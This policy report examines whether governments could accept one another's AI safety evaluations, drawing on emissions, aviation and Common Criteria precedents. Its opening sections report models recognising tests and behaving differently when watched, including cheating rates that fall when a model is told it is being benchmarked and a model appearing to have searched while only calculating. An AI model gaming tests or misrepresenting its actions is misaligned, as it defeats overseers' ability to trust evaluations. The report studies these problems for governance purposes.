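A second laboratory test would not have caught the deception, because every competent laboratory would have measured the same clean exhaust. One EU member state's approval of a car is valid in all the others, so the error spread to governments across Europe, which had relied on tests of a car in its special test mode.

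From September 2017, the EU required new types of car to pass a road test as well as the laboratory one. A road test is much harder for a car's software to recognise, but traffic, weather and hills make it less repeatable, and at first regulators let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on the market and fine their manufacturers, so a national approval is no longer the last check.

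### How often models suspect a test

AI evaluators now regularly find signs that a model has recognised a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

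That figure does not measure how often the suspicion affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic has tried to measure this by examining the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

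One measure of test awareness has fallen. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol expressed awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This may not mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests, since Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 noted that such awareness was "not always verbalized". *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

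Models may behave better in tests than in use, as Volkswagen's cars did. A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable models supports this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task that invited cheating, and in some runs told them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Telling them this cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

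Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI, where all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. Perhaps a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence keeps going when it should stop.

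The error can therefore go either way, so a government cannot correct a foreign score by subtracting a standard amount. Even evaluators with good access to a model can disagree about what caused its results. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Another government that received only the scores could not tell which explanation was correct.

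The Volkswagen comparison also fails because a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's emissions software deliberately, so the law could forbid it and investigators could look for it in the code. Banning developers from cheating would not solve the problem for AI models.

### A road test for AI

The nearest AI equivalent of a road test uses real conversations. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for misbehaviour, and the researchers used the resulting rates to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

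The simulated conversations were hard to distinguish from real ones. When the researchers asked a model to sort transcripts, it labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests. It gave that label to at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test.

The forecasts were useful but rough. Among kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 cases out of 13. Predictions based on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were right in 7. The worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

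Simulations can miss rare disasters, which is a more serious gap. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it (1 − e^−0.1). Agents are also hard to simulate, because the evaluator has to imitate all the files and services they might use.

A government needs only a car and some portable equipment to run a road test, but the best conversations for testing a model belong to its developer. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats instead, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. Outside institutes could therefore run a weaker version of this test without the developer's help. For the stronger version, they would have to trust the developer's choice of conversations or get access to private ones.

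### Why a capability score has no pass mark

Standards committees can set a limit for leakage current with a margin of safety because researchers have measured how much current a person can feel and how much can stop the heart. Nobody has comparable measurements linking a model's score on chemistry questions to the chance that somebody makes a weapon. The same score may also be acceptable in a model with strong safeguards and a few vetted users, but alarming in one that anybody can download.

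The knowledge that could help a poisoner can also help a toxicologist, so a high capability score isn't a fault. Developers compete to raise many of the scores that worry governments. A pass mark would have to separate an ability from its misuse, which a test of ability alone cannot do.

Singapore AISI suggests two substitutes. Evaluators can name some failures they will not tolerate at all, and they can compare a system with its predecessor, similar systems or people doing the same job. Both are practical, but if each model is compared only with its predecessor, small increases in danger over ten models could add up to a large one, just as a string of minor changes to a firewall can add up to a major change.

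Developers' own safety assessments look more like legal arguments than test certificates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion on a series of claims, such as that the company's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It also lists a limitation, which is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A government that wanted to recognise the report's conclusion would have to accept the argument as well as the measurements.

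### When a test finds nothing

Suppose an inspector tests a crane rated for 10 tonnes by having it lift 12.5. If the crane holds, the inspector has good evidence that it can lift 10 tonnes, or 5, because lighter loads strain it less. Attacks on an AI model can't be ranked this way, so a model that resists a thousand difficult prompts may still fail on a simple one that nobody tried.

The strength of a clean result depends on how often the test would miss a real danger. Assume, as in the earlier calculation, that one model in twenty has a serious hazard and that a test misses 30% of hazards. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model has the hazard after a clean result is

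0.05 × 0.3 / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95) = 1.6%.

Suppose some models behave better because they recognise the test, and the miss rate rises to 80%. The same formula then gives 4.0%, so the clean result barely lowers the original 5%. A second government that relied on this result would learn almost nothing about the model's safety.

A defender of AI certification could argue that other certificates rest on judgement too. Common Criteria evaluators pass a firewall after trying and failing to break into it. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer could fly enough test hours to demonstrate this. Engineers instead base their case on the failure rates of parts and the design of backup systems, and regulators judge whether that case is good enough.

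This is a good argument against refusing to recognise AI evaluations until they have a pass mark. But aviation authorities can compare their judgements with decades of accident records and known failure rates, and Common Criteria evaluators share a scale for the strength of an attacker. Even with that scale, the CCRA's members cut mutual recognition to EAL2. AI evaluators have a much shorter record and no agreed scale. UK AISI's early view was that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and the evidence since then that models recognise tests is another reason for caution.

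Institutes could still report their results in the form of a security verdict. An institute could state that four experts with full access to a named version failed to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours, rather than calling the model safe. A government that thought 40 hours too few could run another 40 hours of testing itself.

Such a verdict would also need an expiry date and updates on incidents after release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. OpenAI's experience supports this. The company paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after incidents that led it to rebuild its safeguards, and it turned the failures into new tests. Improving the model's performance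 on those tests made its behaviour in real use safer. Another government that had accepted an earlier clean result for that model would have needed to hear about the incidents as promptly as EASA hears from the FAA about a fault in an American airliner.

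## Would governments rely on one another's tests of models they treat as security matters?

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, 2026). Anthropic disputed the rationale but took both models offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The company presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

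Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and the models returned the next day.

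### Britain loses early access and gets it back

In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun choosing who could use new models first. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official responded that the administration did not approve private companies' releases.

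The dispute with Britain followed in September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a group of American organisations, without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. On 24 September the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an unnamed senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official said this had been US policy for "every new frontier model". An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, the director of the UK AI Security Institute, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic and OpenAI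 declined to comment.

None of them confirmed that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied with it, and the company had also paused some outside cyber tests after a security incident. The official's description of the policy is also hard to reconcile with the British institute's testing of Mythos 5 before its release in June, unless American officials had finished their own tests first.

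The request may also have covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Neither company answered the magazine ITPro's questions about this, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). After the launch, the institute could presumably test the versions customers used, but it was too late to find a flaw before customers did.

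On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes, according to the summary of the Telegraph's account in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The Straits Times reported that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters. The institute's later pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2 is better evidence that it had regained access.

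### Why early access is sensitive

A model that can find software flaws is most valuable to whoever gets it first, because they can repair their own systems, or break into other people's, before anyone else knows about the flaws. The US government therefore has a reason to want access first, even if it trusts British testers completely. Early access to an ordinary product, such as a coffee machine, gives no comparable advantage.

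Governments also worry about theft. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Each institute that receives a model before release is another place from which it could be stolen.

These concerns partly favour mutual recognition. If Britain accepted an American test, the developer would not have to give an unreleased model to a second government. But Britain would be trusting a result it couldn't check. EASA could examine Boeing's designs more closely when it lost confidence in the FAA, whereas in September the British institute could not examine Mythos 5.1 at all.

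### Tests that other governments may not see

Some of the tests are classified too, including the American benchmark for hacking ability. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, predicts that some evaluations will remain classified while scientists standardise others for open international use.

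Suppose the United States tests whether a model can take over the control systems of a particular type of power station. The test questions would reveal where those systems are weak, so American officials would have good reason to keep the questions secret. But if they told another government only that the model had failed, that government would not know how hard the test was or how many attempts the model had. The joint tests between institutes showed that details like these can change the result.

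Officials with security clearance could visit and read the test, much as peer assessors read a laboratory's files. This might work between the United States and a close ally such as Britain, but it would be harder to extend to all ten members of the Network. Under a recognition arrangement, a few governments could therefore see the evidence while the others had to rely on their account of it.

The Common Criteria arrangement shows that secrecy does not always prevent recognition. The NSA runs the American scheme and GCHQ used to run the British one, yet both countries accept foreign certificates for products such as firewalls, though members may refuse them for classified uses. Recognition is much easier for a firewall than for an AI model, because a firewall is usually on open sale and its evaluators look for weaknesses in the firewall itself. Evaluators who test a model's hacking ability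 may learn how to exploit weaknesses in other people's systems.

A model is more like a firewall once it is on general sale. A ministry that wanted an AI assistant to draft letters could reasonably rely on a foreign test of the released version, while the country's intelligence services kept running their own tests. That would save some work but would not replace the tests before release, which are the ones governments disagreed about in 2026.

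### Recognition would run mostly one way

The most advanced models come mostly from companies based in the United States and China, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, and the Telegraph listed it among the developers whose unreleased models the British institute could test again. If governments recognised one another's tests of domestic models, the United States would supply many of the results and Britain almost none.

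Boeing needs European approval for its airliners and Airbus needs American approval, so if the FAA stopped accepting EASA's findings, EASA could stop accepting the FAA's. Britain has no frontier AI developer, so it could not retaliate against the United States in the same way. The 1998 electrical safety annex also offered most of its benefits to one side, and it never came into operation.

Britain can offer skilled testing instead. Narayan (2026) says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute has more than a hundred technical experts. American developers benefit when they can fix the flaws those experts find. This may help explain why Washington reversed its request within weeks, though Narayan's lobbying may have mattered more.

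Even so, Britain's position is weak. The White House could interrupt British testing with just a request to two companies, whereas leaving the aviation agreement takes 60 days' notice.

### What institutes can share

Some information is easier for an institute to share than other information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the other members of the Network. An institute would share useful information if it is not sensitive, does not belong to a company, and could not, if leaked, help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If the information clearly fails any of these conditions, the institute would withhold it, though it might still share it with a trusted ally. It would decide uncertain cases individually.

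The first two columns below follow Thurnherr's three tiers, and the last gives their consequences for mutual recognition.

| Tier | Examples | What another government could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Run similar tests itself |
| Decide case by case | Test results shared after release, detailed test methods, early research, forecasts of risk | Check or reuse a result once the model is on the market |
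| Hold back | Test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Rely on a foreign test before release |

The information that institutes can share most easily is the least useful substitute for a test. Common software and standards make results easier to compare, but each government still has to run its own tests. To accept a foreign result instead, a government needs the result and usually the detailed methods, which are in the middle tier at best. To act before a model's release, it needs information from the bottom tier, which institutes would normally withhold.

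Detailed test methods are particularly hard to share. A foreign government needs to know how hard the testers tried and what tools they used. But as Thurnherr points out, the same details could help a criminal bring out a model's dangerous abilities. An institute could release the number of hours, the testers' experience and the overall success rate while withholding the prompts that worked. The other government would then know roughly how thorough the testing was but couldn't repeat it.

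Companies' interests also limit sharing. A developer that voluntarily gives an institute access can withdraw it if its secrets reach competitors. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, told the prime minister in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about its safety work, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A government may therefore be unable to share the evidence behind a verdict even if it wants to.

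In early 2025, when both institutes had privileged access to developers, Thurnherr warned that they might lose it. Britain did lose it for a time in September 2026 and became one of the countries waiting for American results. Thurnherr also warned that if institutes avoid all duplication, they may come to depend on a single line of research. They could then share the same blind spots, and secrecy makes this problem worse because fewer outsiders can point out what a test has missed.

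### Countries that import models and cannot test them

Most countries have no AI institute, and setting one up would not guarantee access to unreleased models. Even Britain's institute is small compared with the industry it studies. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, put the institute's funding at £80 million a year and global spending on AI at more than £2 trillion, which is more than 25,000 times as much.

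Suppose one of these countries has to decide whether its hospitals may use a new American model. If the United States shared its test results, the health ministry could learn whether expert testers had bypassed the model's safeguards and whether the model could help someone make a weapon, which the ministry could not afford to find out itself. Common Criteria members that accept certificates but don't issue them already benefit in this way.

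But American testers would mainly have looked for dangers to the United States. They might not have checked whether the model gave safe medical advice in the country's own languages or followed its privacy law. The Network's joint tests showed that an agent's safety can vary widely between languages. The ministry could run some of these tests itself, since they need only the released model, local speakers and a fixed list of questions. It could sensibly rely on American findings about weapons and hacking and do its own testing for local problems.

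An importing country would also depend on the judgement and honesty of a government with its own interests. American officials might be reluctant to criticise an important American company, just as Britain was reluctant to challenge a laboratory it had licensed. They might also have security reasons not to disclose an ability they had found. The importing country would have little influence over what they tested unless the arrangement gave it a vote.

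The June order cut off foreigners' access to the two models because Washington considered them a security concern, so importing countries lost the product as well. Anthropic thought the decision was mistaken. The British institute had tested Mythos 5 and could compare both sides' claims with its own results, but countries without such an institute had no similar evidence.

Open-weight models, which anybody can download, leave importers less dependent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more of them. Any competent institute can test such a model without asking the developer or its government, and others can repeat the work, so governments could share the results more easily. But nobody can recall the model if a test finds something dangerous.

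### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued mainly against British laws to slow AI down. He pointed out that the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, and warned that Britain might lose access to them. "That would be counterproductive," he said, according to Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026). When his interviewer asked about compulsory independent tests, he said the same concern applied.

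Critics had already argued the opposite. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in November that voluntary cooperation guaranteed neither access to models before release nor action when the government and a company disagreed about safety. It listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British policy. Business Quarter reported that Metreweli, the day before Reynolds spoke, called on developers to let independent researchers test models before release and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine.

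The events of September support the critics in one respect, because Britain lost early access without having passed any such law. But a law might not have helped, because it could have bound Anthropic in Britain but not the White House. Anthropic would have had to choose between defying its own government and keeping the model out of the British market. Reynolds's warning is plausible in that situation.

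The EU's experience suggests the warning may be exaggerated, since the EU already requires testing and Anthropic has adapted to its rules. However, the EU is a much larger market than Britain, and it mostly lets developers arrange their own tests. A British law that required the government to test every model first would be stricter.

Mutual recognition could reduce the risk that a British testing law would drive developers away. If parliament let companies meet the requirement with a test by a trusted foreign institute, a developer that had already gone through American testing would have little reason to avoid Britain. This would work only if the American government agreed to share enough of the results, because otherwise British officials would know only that a test had taken place.

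The government has been less consistent than Reynolds's remarks suggest. In March its AI minister said the institute needed no extra legal powers, according to Hersey's *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (2026). By October Narayan was promising to legislate "wherever necessary". Ministers want to seek an international agreement first, during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

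In November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne. Working there would reduce the risk of theft, because the developer would not have to send the model abroad. But any British experts working inside Anthropic in June would have lost access to Mythos 5, because the American order covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

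### The United States and China

In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. GCSP sees this as a sign that even rivals are beginning to agree on the worst dangers. It also notes that American and Chinese bodies both favour some testing before release, and that governments have similar worries: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control.

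Governments can agree about the dangers and still be far from accepting each other's tests. If the United States gave China a detailed account of what an unreleased American model could do, Chinese developers might learn which research was worth copying. China would have the same worry about its own models. Each government might also suspect the other of hiding a model's dangerous ability in order to use it.

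The protocol would still need a way to decide which models it covered. GCSP reports support for a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations in training, combined with unusually advanced abilities. The two governments could apply the calculation threshold without exchanging test results, though each would have to trust the other's figures. To assess abilities, they could start with tests of released models, especially open-weight ones, because each side could download the other's model and check the results itself.

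## What forms of recognition have been proposed for AI evaluations?

Proposals for AI range from standardising only the contents of evaluation reports to letting one authority's verdict replace another's test. Most involve much less than full mutual recognition. By late 2026 governments had jointly tested some models and published advice on reporting, but no government was known to have agreed to accept another's verdict on a frontier model.

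The table lists the main forms, from those that need the least trust to those that need the most.

| Form | What the second regulator receives | What it still decides | Repeated work it can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common report format | A report with agreed contents | Whether the test was good enough and what the result means | Chasing missing details, and tests it can see were adequate |
| Joint or witnessed testing | The same logs as the first regulator | What the logs show and how to respond | Building and running the test twice |
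| Recognition of an evaluator | A finding that the evaluator is competent and independent | Which tests to require and what result to accept | Vetting the evaluator again |
| Acceptance of a verdict | A conclusion that the model meets a requirement | Whether local conditions call for anything more | The test and the review of its results |

### A common report

AI companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least* (Christoph, 2026) argues that other regulators should be able to use the same report. Under this proposal, each report would include a summary of the model version, the evaluators' access, their elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. For red-teaming, the summary would also say who attacked the model, for how long and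 under what constraints. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation met its own threshold. If every regulator wrote its own template, a company might have to prepare five different packages.

Christoph describes this as recognition "without full mutual recognition". Governments would have to agree on what a report contains but could keep different safety standards. He asked the AI Office to publish a template before it gained enforcement powers in August 2026, and the Network to agree on minimum contents at its next directors' meeting. There is no sign that either did so in the form he wanted.

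The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already requires developers to explain how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's capabilities. They must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The Code does not set a common layout that would make two companies' reports easy to compare. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a more specific reporting standard for developers, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks.

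The most detailed official advice on the subject is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series of posts by members of the Network. It recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose and methods, the model's settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. If another model graded the answers, evaluators should give that model's version and prompt, and say how far people checked its grading. They should also mention questions whose answers depend on time or place, such as who is prime minister of Canada.

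The Canadian post recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. If a foreign regulator also received the result for each question, and both models had answered the same questions, it could compare them question by question, which is usually more precise than comparing totals.

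Public reports should leave out dangerous questions and answers, successful jailbreaks, and enough of the test questions to keep them out of training data. But under the Canadian post's advice, evaluators could send jailbreak methods securely to trusted bodies, such as the Network's members. This would give other governments much of what they need to judge how hard the testers tried. No member has to send anything, because the post is only advice, like the best practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) completed in July.

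### A cyber report crosses a border

Suppose the British institute tests a new model's hacking ability, and the developer lets it send the report to Japan. Suppose also that Japan requires extra security for any model that solves more than half of a certain kind of hacking task within ten attempts. (Japan has no such rule, and the figures are invented.)

| Field | What the British report contains | What Japan does with it |
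|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether the model can break into a company's network without human help | Confirms that this matches its own rule |
| Model version | The version of 3 March, without safeguards | Asks the developer what has changed since |
| Access | 20 working days; evaluators could read the model's reasoning but could not train it further | Accepts this, but notes that a thief who retrained the model might get more out of it |
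| Elicitation | Prompts tuned on separate tasks; ten attempts at each task | Accepts the successes but does not treat the failures as proof of safety |
| Result and uncertainty | 45 of 60 tasks solved, or 75%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 84% | Applies its threshold of 50% |
| Checks | Staff read the logs of every success and found no cheating | Reads a sample of the logs |
| Limits | No human defenders, no Japanese software, no test of the released version's safeguards | Tests the software and the safeguards itself |
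| Interests and omissions | No payment from the developer; working attack code removed | Asks to see the code securely if it doubts a result |

Japan can apply its rule immediately, because the whole interval is above 50%. The interval leaves out the effect of elicitation, but better prompts would probably only raise the score. If the threshold were 70%, the result would be inconclusive, and Japan would have to ask for more testing or decide under uncertainty. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take roughly 290 tasks, since 0.75 × 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.05)² = 288.

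Japan could check for faults in the British software by rerunning six of the tasks ten times each, for 60 runs instead of the original 600, though the developer would have to provide the version of the model without safeguards. Japan would also try Japanese-language jailbreaks on the released model and test it against software that Japanese power companies use. Like EASA validating an American airliner, Japan would concentrate on subjects it had a specific reason to check.

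The report would help Japan much less if the model had solved only 10 of the 60 tasks, because a better team might have got it to solve more.

### Could a common format freeze the methods?

One objection to standards of this kind is that they come too early. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) support standards for AI evaluation but warn that rigid ones could hold back a young field. Extra procedures might discourage new evaluators when talent is already scarce. Standards could also make people think the risks were under control. According to the Canadian post, overly rigid approaches may also encourage gaming.

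Christoph replies that a common format can describe many different methods. Regulators would standardise how evaluators document their results but let them choose their tests, as Krummeck favoured for the Common Criteria. In its outline for a general standard on AI testing, NIST, the American standards agency, similarly planned to avoid detailed recommendations on methods because they were changing so quickly.

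Still, a reporting template can influence how evaluators test. If it has a box for a percentage, they have some reason to prefer tests that produce one, and an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour may look incomplete by comparison. A good template would let evaluators leave a box empty if they explained why. It would also need frequent revision. Paskov and colleagues suggest updating standards every 12 months, or sooner if somebody raises a well-founded concern.

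The false sense of security is harder to prevent because a complete report can still describe a poor test. Regulators would have to read the contents rather than just check that every field was filled in.

### Testing together

Two governments can test a model together so that neither has to rely on the other's account of the test. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the activities of the EU's AI Office and the British institute by how closely the two should cooperate. It recommends that they jointly test models after release, but test separately when the work requires sensitive information or special access.

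As examples of joint testing, Thurnherr and colleagues point to pre-deployment tests that Britain carried out with the United States, Japan and Singapore. The Network's exercises, which used released models, showed another advantage of joint testing, because the teams could read the same transcripts and find out why their scores differed.

The partners can still reach different conclusions. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the partners interpret results separately when the methods are uncertain. Separate interpretation keeps some of the independence of a second test with little extra work, but it can't reveal a danger that the shared test wasn't designed to find.

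The British institute and the AI Office would also make awkward partners because developers give the institute access voluntarily, while the AI Office enforces the law. A developer might refuse a joint test if it feared the AI Office would use the results against it. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest starting with a memorandum of understanding, which could settle in advance what the AI Office may do with the results. When they wrote, in March 2025, the AI Office had not carried out any technical evaluations, so Britain would have supplied most of the experience.

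The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends a similar path for a wider group of countries. It proposes starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, including joint red-teaming under controlled conditions, and only then moving "gradually" towards mutual recognition of results. Experts from Beijing and Cambridge led the work, and most contributors came from Chinese companies and institutions. The report does not represent any government's position, but it shows that some Chinese and Western experts can agree on where to begin.

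A government that could not contribute to a joint test might send an official to watch one. Accreditation bodies witness assessments in this way, and doing so would let a small country check that the testers followed their stated method. The proposals contain much less about witnessed tests than about joint ones.

### Trusting the evaluator

Governments could also recognise private evaluators, whose reports would then be acceptable in several countries. Some evaluators have begun by writing rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such organisations, has a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped to write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard:

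- It asks for a version close to the one the developer will release, and for another without safeguards. It says in its public report if its access was inadequate.
- It sometimes accepts money to cover the cost of a test, but never on terms that depend on the result.
- It chooses its own methods and controls its own conclusions.
- Developers may see its report before publication and ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.
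- It says whether anything it removed materially affects its conclusions.

SecureBio has applied AEF-1's practices to models including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but compliance appears to rest on the evaluator's own word. The standard also seems to deal mainly with whether an evaluator is honest and well placed to do the work, so an evaluator could meet every condition above and still be bad at finding dangers. Laboratory accreditation also covers competence, and an AI equivalent would need to measure skill, for example by testing whether evaluators can find a flaw planted in a model.

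Paskov and colleagues propose a taskforce of independent experts within the institutions that the AI Act created. It would write standards for evaluations, approve outside evaluators, review them regularly and audit the results of developers, evaluators and the AI Office. If other countries trusted the taskforce, they could accept its list of approved evaluators, so evaluators would not need a separate review in each country.

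The EU does not appear to have created this taskforce, and Christoph still described it as a proposal in February 2026. (The Code's existing Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, has the different job of helping companies apply the Code consistently.) But Paskov and colleagues wanted evaluations to have four qualities, and the Code requires three of them:

- internal validity, meaning that the result is true of the test setting and not a product of faulty methods
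- external validity, meaning that the result says something about the model's behaviour elsewhere
- reproducibility, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.

The fourth quality is portability, meaning that different institutions can easily run and assess the same evaluation on their own equipment. Portability matters most for recognition abroad, but the Code's list leaves it out.

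The Code doesn't require evaluators to be accredited either. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's safety rules, suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, three years of relevant work or having designed a widely used evaluation. The developer picks the outside evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office. Developers therefore have even more freedom than vendors under the Common Criteria, who must use a laboratory that a government has licensed. Christoph suggests a simple form of accreditation that a new evaluator could complete within six months.

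American officials have tried another approach in an agreement that Scale announced with CAISI's predecessor. The government could help create the benchmarks, Scale would run the tests, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the government. Voluntary sharing makes testing more attractive to developers, but it would be a poor basis for recognition abroad. A foreign regulator would need to know about every official test, but a developer could share good results and withhold bad ones.

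Paying for assessments is another problem. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, would help to start. The Gujarat reform combined such a fund with random assignment of auditors, so a fund alone might not stop evaluators from trying to please the developers who choose them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) sees outside assessments as a way to confirm developers' claims and add expertise "where appropriate", which suggests that its members want some control over when assessments happen.

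### Accepting another authority's verdict

Few proposals explain how one government would accept another's conclusion about a frontier model. Thurnherr and colleagues list mutual recognition of evaluation results in a table of ideas for Britain and the EU, but they write much more about compatible methods and dividing the work. The World Internet Conference only recommends exploring mutual recognition. This caution is understandable, since Thurnherr and colleagues expect that Britain and the EU might want different thresholds for some risks.

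A private label might spread more easily than recognition by treaty, because a company in any country could decide to buy only labelled products. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has announced a programme in which developers can practise on private tests and then take an official one. It also plans a risk label based on benchmark results. Governments would still have to decide whether the label was informative about the dangers that concerned them, and a fixed benchmark is a weak test of whether a model could help a skilled attacker.

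*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes much further, proposing an international agency that would certify each country's system for regulating frontier AI, and an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries without a certified system. Governments would then rely on the agency's judgement of one another's whole regulatory systems. The threat of losing chips would give governments a strong reason to join, which most recognition agreements lack, but it would also give the countries that control chip exports great power over the rest. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

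### What EU law already allows

The EU's AI Act provides for recognition of foreign assessments, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. These include some systems used in hiring and some that act as safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 39 allows a certifier outside the EU to do the work of a European one if the EU has an agreement with its country and the certifier meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. The Act's explanatory text (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 127*) links this to the EU's commitments under world trade law and says the Commission should actively pursue such agreements.

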